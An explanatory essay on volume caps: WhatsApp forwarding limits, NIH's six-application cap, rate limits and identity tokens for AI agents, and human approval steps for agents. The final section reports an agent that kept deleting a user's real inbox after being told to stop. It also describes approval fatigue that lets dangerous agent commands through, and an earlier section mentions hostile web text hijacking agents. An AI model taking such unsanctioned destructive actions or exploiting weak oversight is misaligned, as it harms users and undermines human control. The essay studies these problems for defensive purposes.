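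According to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020), WhatsApp announced about two weeks later that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. The limit would have caused part of that fall even if just as many people had chosen to forward such messages. For example, if people had been sending them to a little over three chats at a time and now sent each to one, the count would drop by 70%.

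The company's figure also doesn't count text that people copied and pasted into new messages, which Gadgets 360 points out was still possible. It doesn't show how many of the missing messages were false, or whether fewer people believed rumours. Tariq (2020), in *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%*, mentions that the company had seen a surge in forwarding in the weeks before the change, and some of that surge might have faded anyway. Still, a fall of 70% in two weeks is large, and the new rule is the most likely reason for most of it.

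### Why a limit slows some messages and stops others

Suppose 50 people see a message in a group, and some of them forward it to as many chats as the limit allows at once. The number of new chats that each chat leads to is then 50 times the share of people who forward the message times the limit. The message keeps spreading if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

| Share of people who forward it | New chats per chat, limit of 20 | New chats per chat, limit of 5 | New chats per chat, limit of 1 |
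|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 6% | 60 | 15 | 3 |

A message that 1% of people forward spreads under a limit of five and dies out under a limit of one. A message that 6% forward spreads under either. (The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores people who see the message twice.)

The one-chat rule also applies only after five forwards. At 1%, the message reaches about 160 chats in its first five rounds and about 100 more before it dies out. If the limit had stayed at five chats, rounds six to ten alone would have added more than 15,000. The rule therefore does little for people who see a rumour early and mostly benefits the much larger number who would have seen it later.

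The limit applies to the number of chats, regardless of how many people are in each. WhatsApp raised the maximum group size from 256 members to 1,024 in 2022, so a single forward can now reach four times as many people as when the company set the limits.

### Testing the limits on real networks

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, studied the earlier limits independently. Researchers cannot see private chats, so they joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, open to anyone with an invitation link. They collected messages for 75 days around each country's election and tracked about 784,000 different images. Images are easier to follow than text because people usually forward them unaltered.

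They then built a network of the groups, linking any two that shared a member, and used a method from epidemiology to simulate a message spreading across it. Each user starts as "susceptible", becomes "exposed" when the message appears in one of their groups, and becomes "infected" when they forward it. The researchers ran the simulation with forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

Lower limits made the message spread about ten times more slowly. In their conclusion, the researchers report a slowdown of up to a hundred times with a limit of five instead of the original 256. But a highly viral message still reached the whole connected network, whatever the limit.

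That second result follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the basic version nobody ever loses interest, so any message that keeps moving eventually reaches everyone, and a limit can only delay it. In the real data, however, about 80% of the images lasted no more than two days, and nearly 80% appeared only once. Melo and colleagues added a version in which messages expire, and found that those lasting long enough still reached most users. But they ran it only with the limit of five, so we can't tell from it how many messages a lower limit would have stopped.

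How much a delay helps depends on how fast people post. When the researchers used the real gaps between posts and a forwarding limit of five, the message reached 60% of users in the Indian groups within 200 minutes, but took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users in the Indonesian groups. A fact-checker could do a lot in that time in Indonesia but very little in India. The Indian groups also showed more automated, spam-like posting. The researchers set the chance of sharing at 10% in these simulations, which is more realistic for an alarming rumour than for an ordinary picture.

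The study came before the one-chat rule and covered only public political groups, so it does not test WhatsApp's current limits on ordinary family chats. It does suggest that the limits are least effective against the most contagious messages. Melo and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp temporarily restrict suspected users and content during elections, but this would require judging which users and content to restrict, which a plain cap avoids.

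### Six grant applications a year

A grant application to NIH can take months to write, and that labour used to limit how many anyone submitted. If each took 100 hours, forty would take about two years of full-time work. If AI cut the time to five hours each, one person could write forty in five weeks.

Generative AI saves the applicant almost all the labour of preparing applications, but it does not reduce the reviewers' work. NIH assigns three reviewers to each application and forbids them to use generative AI for their critiques. Forty applications therefore need 120 critiques, which take 480 hours of other scientists' time at four hours each.

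In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written, and that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. In an August notice, NIH (2025) justified the rules by saying that rapid mass submission could unfairly strain the review system, and that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit "more than 40 distinct applications" in a single round. The rules took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025.

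New applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count towards the six. Training grants and conference grants do not. When several scientists lead a project jointly, the application counts against each of them, but not against anyone in a lesser role such as co-investigator, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), written for its staff.

The cap is much easier to enforce than the ban on AI writing, because NIH can count a scientist's applications but nobody can reliably prove whether a person or an AI wrote a paragraph. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* tells investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, which mainly restrains honest applicants. Applicants also have an incentive to use AI. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study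 of proposals from two large universities, in which those with more signs of AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win NIH money, though they were also less distinct from work that funders had already supported. The cap leaves that incentive in place for a scientist's first six applications.

### Record numbers despite the cap

NIH was still enforcing the limit in May 2026, when it reminded scientists that the limit was partly a response to rising numbers of AI-generated applications (NIH, 2026). The total number of applications has still kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), a September notice, reports a record 33,640 applications for the review round that ended in May 2026. More than 35,000 were already under review for the round ending in January 2027, before the deadlines for small businesses.

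NIH review panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. NIH began this as an emergency measure after a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 left it with more than 32,000 applications to review (Jacobson, 2026, *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*). It is keeping the measure because of what it calls an unprecedented number of applications.

The cap could never have cut the total number of applications by much, so it would be wrong to conclude that it has failed. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If 1,000 applicants submit an average of two applications each, and the 13 who exceed six submit ten each, the cap removes 52 of the 2,000 applications, or 2.6%. If one in twenty of the other applicants then submits one more than before, the reduction almost disappears.

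A cap per person also allows someone who used to apply once a year to apply six times. To hold down the total number of applications, NIH would need either a much lower cap, which would affect many more honest applicants, or another way to choose which applications get a full review.

AI may not be the main reason for the increase, either. NIH's September notice doesn't mention AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the number of awards fell in both 2025 and 2026, and scientists who have lost a grant have a strong reason to apply again.

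Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders around the world also rose, by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. The rise was 142% for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the analysis, say it is not yet possible to determine how much of the increase is due to AI. They consider bans on AI writing impossible to enforce and want funders to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the researcher's record. A record is harder to produce with AI than a proposal, but newcomers don't have one, so the change would probably put them at a disadvantage.

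### Caps on books, companies and grants

Amazon introduced a much looser cap in September 2023, when it limited people who self-publish on its site to three new titles a day. The cap won't affect honest novelists, but it allows more than 1,000 titles a year, so it stops only publishing on an industrial scale. A shop can handle that volume more easily than a funder can because it doesn't need three experts to read each book.

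In April 2026, after Congress renewed a grant programme for small companies, NIH announced a yearly limit on applications from each company, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. This limit may be easier to get around than the one on scientists, since an owner can register a second company and apply through it.

NIH has also asked for views on a separate cap on how many research grants one scientist may hold at once. In NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), 27% of the responses were in favour, 40% were against and 32% were mixed. The proposal would spread money among more people but do little about the reviewers' workload, because a scientist with no grants could still submit as many applications as the cap on applications allows.

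### Why people can't easily get around these caps

Each cap depends on one operator controlling the channel. Every WhatsApp message goes through WhatsApp's own software, and only NIH can hand out its money. People can leave WhatsApp for another app, but their relatives and neighbours may not follow.

The operator also has to be able to tell one person from another. A WhatsApp account needs a phone number. Ordinary users have one or two, and few would buy another just to forward a rumour. A political campaign can buy a hundred, so phone numbers give much weaker protection against organised groups. The limit works mainly because ordinary people get bored of forwarding a message to one chat after another, but an organised group could write its own software to do this.

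Inventing extra scientists is much harder, because reviewers judge whether the investigator has the expertise for the project, and an invented scientist would have no publications and no employer to back the application. It is easier for someone who has used up six applications to ask a colleague to lead the seventh, and then join it themselves as a co-investigator. This is legal if the colleague really leads the work, but the application counts toward the colleague's own limit of six. A laboratory with five eligible investigators can therefore submit at most 30 applications a year.

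### Who loses

The forwarding limit slows true messages as much as false ones. Once a flood warning has been forwarded many times, people who want to send it to their family, their neighbours and their child's school must forward it to one chat at a time. The limit also slows a correction to a rumour if the correction spreads by forwarding. The delay therefore helps the truth catch up only when it spreads another way, such as on television, or when someone needs time to check the facts.

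Melo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that misinformation in WhatsApp groups tends to reach more people than other messages do, so a limit on the most-forwarded messages may slow misinformation more than the rest. Someone with an urgent warning can still send it to ten chats by forwarding it ten times. This is tiresome, but a person who thinks a neighbour's house is about to flood will probably do it.

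The NIH limit hurts scientists who honestly write a lot of applications. In *What the New NIH Grant Submission Cap Means for Investigators*, the UW School of Nursing expects little effect on most of its staff, but more on those who have relied on submitting many variations of similar ideas. UC Davis told its researchers of a "definite concern" that the policy would hurt some of them. The limit is tighter than it sounds because resubmissions count. A scientist who submits three new applications, has all three rejected, and then revises and resubmits them has used up the year's allowance on three ideas.

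The cap also hurts researchers more when money is scarce. If each application has a 15% chance of success, six give a 62% chance of at least one grant and ten give 80%. If the chance falls to 10%, six give only 47% and ten give 65%. These figures treat the results as independent, which overstates the chances if a panel that dislikes one idea also dislikes its variations. For a researcher whose salary comes from grants, the difference between six and ten applications can determine whether the laboratory stays open.

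A limit on applications can also restrict junior scientists who haven't reached it themselves. If a senior colleague has already reached the limit, a junior scientist who planned to lead a project jointly with them has to drop them as joint leader or wait until the next year.

These losses are partly other scientists' gains, because NIH has a fixed budget and funding someone's ninth application leaves less for everyone else. The cap harms science as a whole only if the applications it keeps out are better than the ones NIH funds instead. That will sometimes be true for a gifted and prolific investigator, but it is much less likely for someone who submits 40 applications in one round.

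## Rate limits for AI agents

WhatsApp and NIH can cap volume because every forwarded message or grant application has to go through them. AI agents have no such single channel. An agent may run on one company's model and another company's software, and visit hundreds of websites in an afternoon. A rate limit, which caps how many actions one person, account or system may take in a given time, could apply at any of these points. But websites mostly set their limits to keep servers running, and a pace the server can handle is usually far too fast to protect the people whose records it holds.

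### The token bucket

The standard way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each user has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Every action uses one token, and a user whose bucket is empty has to wait. A user who starts with a full bucket can therefore take at most b + rt actions in t minutes, using the b tokens already there and the rt that arrive. The capacity b limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate r limits the long-run pace.

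Suppose an online directory of people allows each user ten lookups a minute. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a blog post from a company that filters traffic for many websites, gives a typical human pace as one request every ten seconds, or six a minute. But a person stops after a few minutes, while an agent can make 14,400 lookups in 24 hours. An investigator spending five minutes on each lookup would complete 96 in an eight-hour day. The limit protects the server from a flood of requests, but it lets one user with an agent look up 150 times as many people a day as the investigator could.

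The same mechanism can enforce a much slower pace. With a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 20 a day, a user can make at most 40 lookups in the first day and an average of 20 a day after that. The directory could run this bucket alongside the faster one. Even so, a user could make about 7,300 lookups a year. A lower limit would reduce that total, but a genealogist might use up her allowance in an afternoon.

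### What to count

Requests are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of harm, partly because a single request can return a list of a thousand names. Even when an agent has to open 20 pages to identify one person, it can identify 720 people a day by opening ten pages a minute. The hired investigator in the earlier example identified about one person a day. To hold the agent to that rate, the site would have to limit each user to 20 pages a day, and ordinary readers would leave.

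*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of agents that use browsers, suggests fitting the quota to the task. An agent told to summarise a page has no reason to post comments, so software could interrupt it when it takes far more steps than a summary needs. The study notes that strict quotas hinder exploratory work and may not prevent a single very damaging act. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes letting an agent take only a set number of actions before it consults a person. The paper acknowledges that the number of actions does not directly measure risk, but an agent that can take more steps can bring about more outcomes, including bad ones.

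Money is a better unit when the danger is financial loss. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a ceiling above which a person must approve an agent's payment. An agent limited to $100 per payment could still spend $99,000 by making 1,000 payments of $99, so the proposal also caps the total. It would also have firms monitor the total across all agents built on the same model, since an update that causes one to make a mistake may affect the rest at the same time. In *RATION* (2026), software extracts both kinds of limit from the user's instructions, so a request to spend no more than $200 on two tickets would also restrict what the agent can do. But a spending cap does not limit free lookups.

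Another option is to cap only the acts that can't be undone, such as deleting a file or publishing a post, and let the agent read and draft without limit. Some developers avoid such acts altogether. One of the 35 interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) designed a product so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". It is difficult to decide which acts to cap. Looking up a woman's address can seem harmless because it changes nothing on the website, but once someone has learned where she lives, that can't be undone.

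A rate limit that counts the distinct people affected comes closest to the one that manual labour used to impose, because labour restricted how many people someone could harm, however many pages that took. A cap of ten people a month stays at ten even when a better model makes each search easier. The user can open one person's record fifty times, as a biographer might need to, but has to decide which ten people are worth looking up. A low cap therefore also restores some of the old need to choose targets.

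This count is harder to keep than a count of requests. The site has to know whom each record is about and count every person on a list, rather than counting the list once. A forum can count the accounts that a user views but not the people whom strangers discuss in their posts. The site also has to keep a log of who looked up whom, and a leak of that log could itself cause harm. The count also gives equal weight to someone who received an unwanted text and someone who lost their savings.

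These limits do not restore the chance that someone will refuse a harmful search, because they cap the number of searches regardless of purpose. A cap of ten lets a stalker search for one target but blocks a researcher's eleventh legitimate search.

### Who can enforce a limit

Four parties could enforce a rate limit on agents, and each sees a different part of what an agent does.

| Who sets the limit | What they can see | What they mostly miss | Does it bind an open-weight model run privately? |
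|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | A customer's instructions and the model's answers | The customer's use of other models | No |
| The company running the agent | The user's request and each step the agent takes | What the user does with other agents | No, if users run the agent themselves |
| The site or agency acted upon | Every request that reaches it | The person behind the agent, and activity elsewhere | Yes |
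| Lawmakers and courts | What logs, audits and complaints reveal | Most individual acts | Yes, if they can find the user |

A model provider is well placed to notice one customer investigating hundreds of people across many sites. But each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising, and the provider's limits apply only on its own servers, not to open-weight models run on private computers. Provider limits can therefore hold back casual users, who are probably the majority, but not someone willing to do a little more work.

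The company running the agent has the fullest view because it knows what the user asked for and what the agent did. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes a Cloudflare product that attaches a verified user's identity to every request an organisation sends to an AI model. The organisation can cap each person's spending, and a user who reaches the cap gets no further answers or gets them from a cheaper model. The cap controls the organisation's computing bill, but a user could do considerable harm without reaching it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that budgets and throttling keep services available but lower the quality of the output and need careful tuning. Developers don't seem to rely on them much. Only 3 of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* mentioned stopping an agent that had exceeded its expected time or budget.

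In online shopping, other businesses can push the company behind an AI agent to do better. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that sellers can turn away a company whose agents cause too many returns and disputed charges. This pressure works because sellers lose money when an agent makes a mistake. Someone whose home address an agent has looked up can't apply the same pressure, because they have no dealings with the company that they could cut off.

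A site can count requests from any agent, no matter who built the model or where it runs, but it often can't tell who is behind them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that servers increasingly receive requests from an intermediary instead of a user. If thousands of people use the same agent service, a site that blocks the service because of one abusive user also blocks all the others. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act on one account behind a shared agent by using a Hashed User ID, a scrambled account identifier that Cloudflare generates separately for each domain. This helps only where people have accounts, and it can't reveal that an agent is gathering facts about the same person from fifty sites with a handful of requests to each.

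A legislature can require any of the other parties to set limits, and can make the user liable wherever the model runs. But it relies on someone else to detect violations, and American experience with robocalls suggests that the penalties will be hard to collect. For records about people, the site or agency that holds them is probably best placed to set a limit, because it can tell whose record a user is opening and its limit applies whichever model the user runs.

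### Limits on AI crawlers

Most evidence on limiting automated visitors comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages to train AI models or answer users' questions. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic, so it has an interest in the subject. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

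AI bots can cause problems even for small organisations that are happy to share their data. The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, publishes its measurements of local water quality for anyone to use. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots made up 80% to 95% of the traffic to the institute's site over 20 days. The institute wanted to block the bots because they slowed the site for human visitors, not to restrict access to its data.

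Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. Crawlers from major AI companies generally obey it, while several AI applications do so inconsistently, according to research cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) found stronger protection in blocking by reverse proxies, intermediaries that receive a site's traffic before the site does, though few sites used it at the time. That has been changing. Cloudflare, one of the largest intermediaries, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. A year later, it let all its customers set separate rules for search engines, agents and training crawlers (*Your site, your rules*, 2026).

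In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured how popular sites treat agents (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They repeatedly requested the same pages with identical software, changing only the name the software gave. They counted a refusal only if three requests under an ordinary browser's name succeeded at about the same time.

| Name the software gave | Share of 4,705 popular sites that refused it |
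|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT's fetcher, which opens pages for a user | 21.2% |
| Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

In a sample of less popular sites, about a fifth still refused training crawlers, but only 8% to 11% refused the fetchers that act for a user. Site owners may not always have chosen to refuse fetchers, since 88% of fetcher refusals in the main test came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them. Cloudflare and another intermediary, Akamai, handled traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

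Sites that can't tell one careful agent from a thousand that make too many requests often block them all, which amounts to a rate limit of zero, and some of the harm falls on the agents' users. In a small test on 38 pages that blocked agents, Chen and colleagues had AI models answer questions using either the block page or the real one. The answers differed materially for nearly every page. About 61% of the refusals depended on the agent's name alone. This creates a perverse incentive, because an agent that identifies itself honestly loses access that an undeclared one would keep.

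These measurements concern server load and publishers' control of their content. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the blocking protects the people the pages describe.

### Why cheap accounts defeat a limit

A per-account limit restrains people only if they can't easily get more accounts. If an account costs a and allows n targets, the limit adds a/n to the cost of each target. With $1 accounts and a cap of ten targets, that is ten cents. To offset the $297 per target that cheaper unmasking saves in the earlier example, an account with the same cap would have to cost $2,970, which no honest user would pay. A limit therefore works much better if each person can have only one account than if accounts are expensive.

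Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, likewise argues that rate limits in general need to be based on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a particular piece of hardware. It says a site then only needs to know that each visitor is below the limit, not who they are.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the web can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return as a new one. Logging in everywhere with an established account makes people accountable, but it lets another company see which sites they visit. Cloudflare says no widely used system makes visitors both anonymous and accountable.

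### Agent identifiers and signed traffic

A protocol called Web Bot Auth at least lets sites find out which company operates an agent. The operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own web domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The site checks the signature with the public key, so nobody else can pass as that operator. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests, according to Cloudflare.

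Agents seem to get much more access when they can prove their identity. Chen and colleagues found 180 pages that sites refused to serve to their own software when it used the name of Anthropic's fetcher. They then asked the real fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, to open the same pages. It received 77% of them, sites blocked it on only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to open most of the rest. So the sites were mainly refusing software that claimed to be Anthropic's agent without proof. Large companies can prove their agents' identity through published addresses, but researchers and small developers usually can't. Chen and colleagues argue that signatures would let any operator prove it.

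A signature identifies the company but not its users. A site that allows an agent service 1,000 lookups a day cannot divide them fairly among the service's users, so one heavy user may take them all. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding a token in which the user authorises a particular agent to do particular things until a set date. With this token, a site could apply its limit to each person, however many agents that person sends.

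If every request carried a user's identity, sites could record which medical or political pages that user's agent had read. Cloudflare said in 2025 that extending Web Bot Auth to individual users would create an "unacceptable privacy risk". Knowing whose agent is making a request also doesn't show how the agent will behave. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that hostile text on a page can induce a properly authorised agent to use its powers against the wrong target. A rate limit would at least restrict how much damage the agent could do before somebody noticed.

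### Proof of personhood and anonymous limits

A personhood credential would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed such credentials in *Personhood credentials* (2024) as a response to AI that can pass as human. If an issuer gave each person only one, a site could set a limit per person, and opening a hundred accounts would not help anyone exceed it. People could still hand their credential to an agent, but this wouldn't defeat the rate limit, because the agent would use up its owner's allowance.

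The hard part is making sure that nobody gets two identities. An issuer has to check each applicant against everyone already enrolled, which probably means using identity documents or biometrics, and some people lack the documents or have good reason not to trust the issuer. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a person vouches for every browser, bot and website. The scheme can't limit how many identities one person holds, which is the property a rate limit most needs, until there is a digital wallet that restricts pseudonyms.

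Other designs start from an account that the user already has. With Privacy Pass, for example, an AI company might let each logged-in user obtain 100 digital tokens an hour, and the user's agent would use one for each request. A blind signature keeps the user anonymous. The user's software scrambles a random number, the issuer signs it without being able to read it, and the software then unscrambles the signed number. A site can confirm that the token is genuine and unused, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell whose it is. However, nobody can cancel a token once it has been issued, so an abusive user can keep using any they have left.

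A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, works more like a private token bucket. The user holds one credential with a balance. For each request, the site checks that the balance is high enough, deducts from it and returns a new credential, without learning the balance or recognising the user. A site that detects abuse can withhold the new credential.

In June 2026, Mozilla described a plan called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) to use these methods across the web. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) lists Google, Microsoft and Shopify among the other companies behind it. A business that knows its users, such as a VPN provider with paying subscribers, would give them endorsements. Another site could exchange an endorsement for a credential with a rate limit, without learning which business had vouched for the visitor. An agent could carry its user's credentials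 and would get no more access than the user. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft internet standard from July, has a similar aim for web agents generally.

Mozilla acknowledges that many of PACT's details and its security analysis are unfinished. Because a site can't see which issuer vouched for a visitor, it has to give all newcomers the starting allowance that suits the least reliable issuer. Anonymity also makes it harder to count the people affected. A site could deduct more credit for opening someone's personal record than for showing a restaurant menu. But it couldn't recognise a user who had opened the same record the day before, so a biographer who opened one person's record on fifty different days would use as much credit as someone who opened fifty people's records.

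These systems could also shut people out. Visitors with no subscription, phone number or established account would still face today's checks, including CAPTCHAs, which Mozilla says bots now solve faster and more reliably than people do. Cloudflare warns that a system that lets people prove something can turn into one that requires them to prove it. If sites required tokens from approved devices, people with old phones or unusual browsers would lose access. Google proposed such a scheme and abandoned it in 2023. Cloudflare suggests judging any new method by whether anyone in the world could still build their own device and browser and use the web with it.

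### Fees and proof-of-work

Some sites now charge agents. Chen and colleagues found that 3.9% of the refusals of AI agents and crawlers they measured were requests for payment. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for access, extending paid access beyond crawlers (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Galilee and colleagues imagine a recipe site that earns a fraction of a cent per page, and a non-profit that lets visitors who exceed its rate limit pay to continue.

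Charging agents per page does little to protect people, though it is a sensible way to pay for servers. At a tenth of a cent per page, opening 20 pages to identify someone adds two cents to the few dollars spent on the model. When users can pay to exceed a limit, the site collects the money while the person in the record bears the harm. Payments also create a privacy problem for readers, since each one leaves a receipt showing which agent fetched which page.

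Proof-of-work requires visitors to spend computing time instead of money. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993, first presented in 1992), Dwork and Naor proposed requiring anyone who wants to use a shared resource to first compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function. One of their examples was a square root modulo a large prime, which takes many multiplications to find but only one to check. A person who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice the work, but a spammer who sends a million would need far more computers.

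AI crawlers have revived the idea. A program called Anubis protects the Linux kernel's code and mailing lists, among other sites. It makes a visitor's browser search for a number that produces a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) starting with four zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts. The visitor then has access for a week.

In *Anubis* (August 2025), Ormandy calculated what solving these puzzles costs a crawler. The free computer Google offers cloud customers can make about two million attempts a second, so it solves a puzzle in about a thirtieth of a second. Ormandy assumed that each of the project's 11,508 followers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, represented one protected website. A crawler could then solve the puzzles for all of them with about six minutes of computing a week, at almost no cost. People with old phones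 or unusual browsers had more trouble, and many complained on the project's forums.

Harder puzzles would not fix this. If an hour of processor time costs five cents, a puzzle that costs a crawler $1 would take that processor 20 hours to solve, and an honest visitor's phone would take longer. *NGCaptcha* (2025) combines a puzzle that takes a browser one or two seconds with an image test. It argues that solving 100,000 challenges would take several days of computing and make large attacks far less feasible, but five days of computing at the same price would cost $6.

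Proof-of-work can still help a site that is short of capacity, because a crawler that doesn't run the puzzle's code gets nothing. But in 2025 Codeberg, which hosts software projects, warned that crawlers seemed to have learned to solve the Anubis puzzles, according to moelf's forum post *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. The Anubis documentation also says that proof-of-work should supplement stronger checks. The method suited spam because a spammer earned very little from each message, so a tiny computing cost could wipe out the profit. A thirtieth of a second of computing will not deter someone who would pay $20 to learn who wrote a bad review.

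## Required human steps for AI agents

A rate limit cannot stop a stalker who needs only one search, but a person who must approve the search could ask what it is for. Many proposals for controlling AI agents therefore include a required human step. But agents work much faster than people can read. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, approve 97% of the actions it asks them about, and in August 2026 the company began replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

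### Six kinds of human step

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it works or afterwards. These options restore different parts of the protection that costly labour used to give.

| What the person does | Does it limit volume? | Does it force a choice of targets? | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the act | Yes | Yes, unless software picks the target | Yes |
| Approves each action | Only if they read every request | Weakly, because the agent has already chosen | Yes |
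| Approves a plan | Hardly, since one plan can cover thousands of acts | Yes, if the plan names the targets | Yes, but only at the start |
| Approves irreversible acts only | For those acts | Weakly, and only for those acts | For those acts |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | No | No | Only for later acts |
| May cancel during a delay | No, because many delays can run at once | No | Only if they are watching |

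The strongest required step is for the user to perform the act. For example, an agent might draft a complaint and leave the user to send it. Even this step is a weaker safeguard when software chooses the target, as it did for the call-centre workers who clicked to launch calls.

A person can approve a plan quickly, but the agent may depart from it unless software enforces what the person approved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

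When the safeguard is a delay, an agent's action goes ahead unless someone objects. If a bank holds an agent's payment for an hour, the customer can cancel it only if she happens to look at her phone in that hour.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions works against harm that the agent repeats. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of 100,000 actions. If 100 are harmful, she has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and can then stop the agent from doing more harm. If only one is harmful, she has a 1% chance of seeing it, and it would be too late to prevent it.

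All six designs assume a reviewer who might object. A stalker would happily approve every step of his own search.

### How many actions one person can check

If agents take n actions a day and a person spends s seconds checking each one, the operator needs ns/28,800 reviewers, since an eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. At 30 seconds a check, one reviewer handles 960 actions a day, so 100,000 actions need about 104 reviewers. Fifty agents could reach that total by taking 2,000 actions a day each. At $25 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $20,800 a day, or 21 cents an action.

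If the company has only one reviewer and she spends 30 seconds on each request, the agents need 104 days to do what they could have done in one day. Letting them work at full speed would leave her 0.29 seconds per request, which is too short for a real check.

Reviewing is even harder when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a careful reviewer who checks about 1,000 a day sees a dangerous one about every ten working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

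### What people do with approval prompts

Most evidence about approvals comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. Claude Code used to require the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching for trouble. That may be partly true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing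 technical details or because the agent was slow or doing too much, which has little to do with preventing harm.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program it writes.

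The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made testers worse at catching the command, but it can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five approved it even early in a session.

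The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared them with. Still, careful professionals report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so warning people of the danger may not be enough.

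Approval requests can also fail to show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of damage to users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases. In 80 of those, the user had switched approvals off. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine whatever the script contains.

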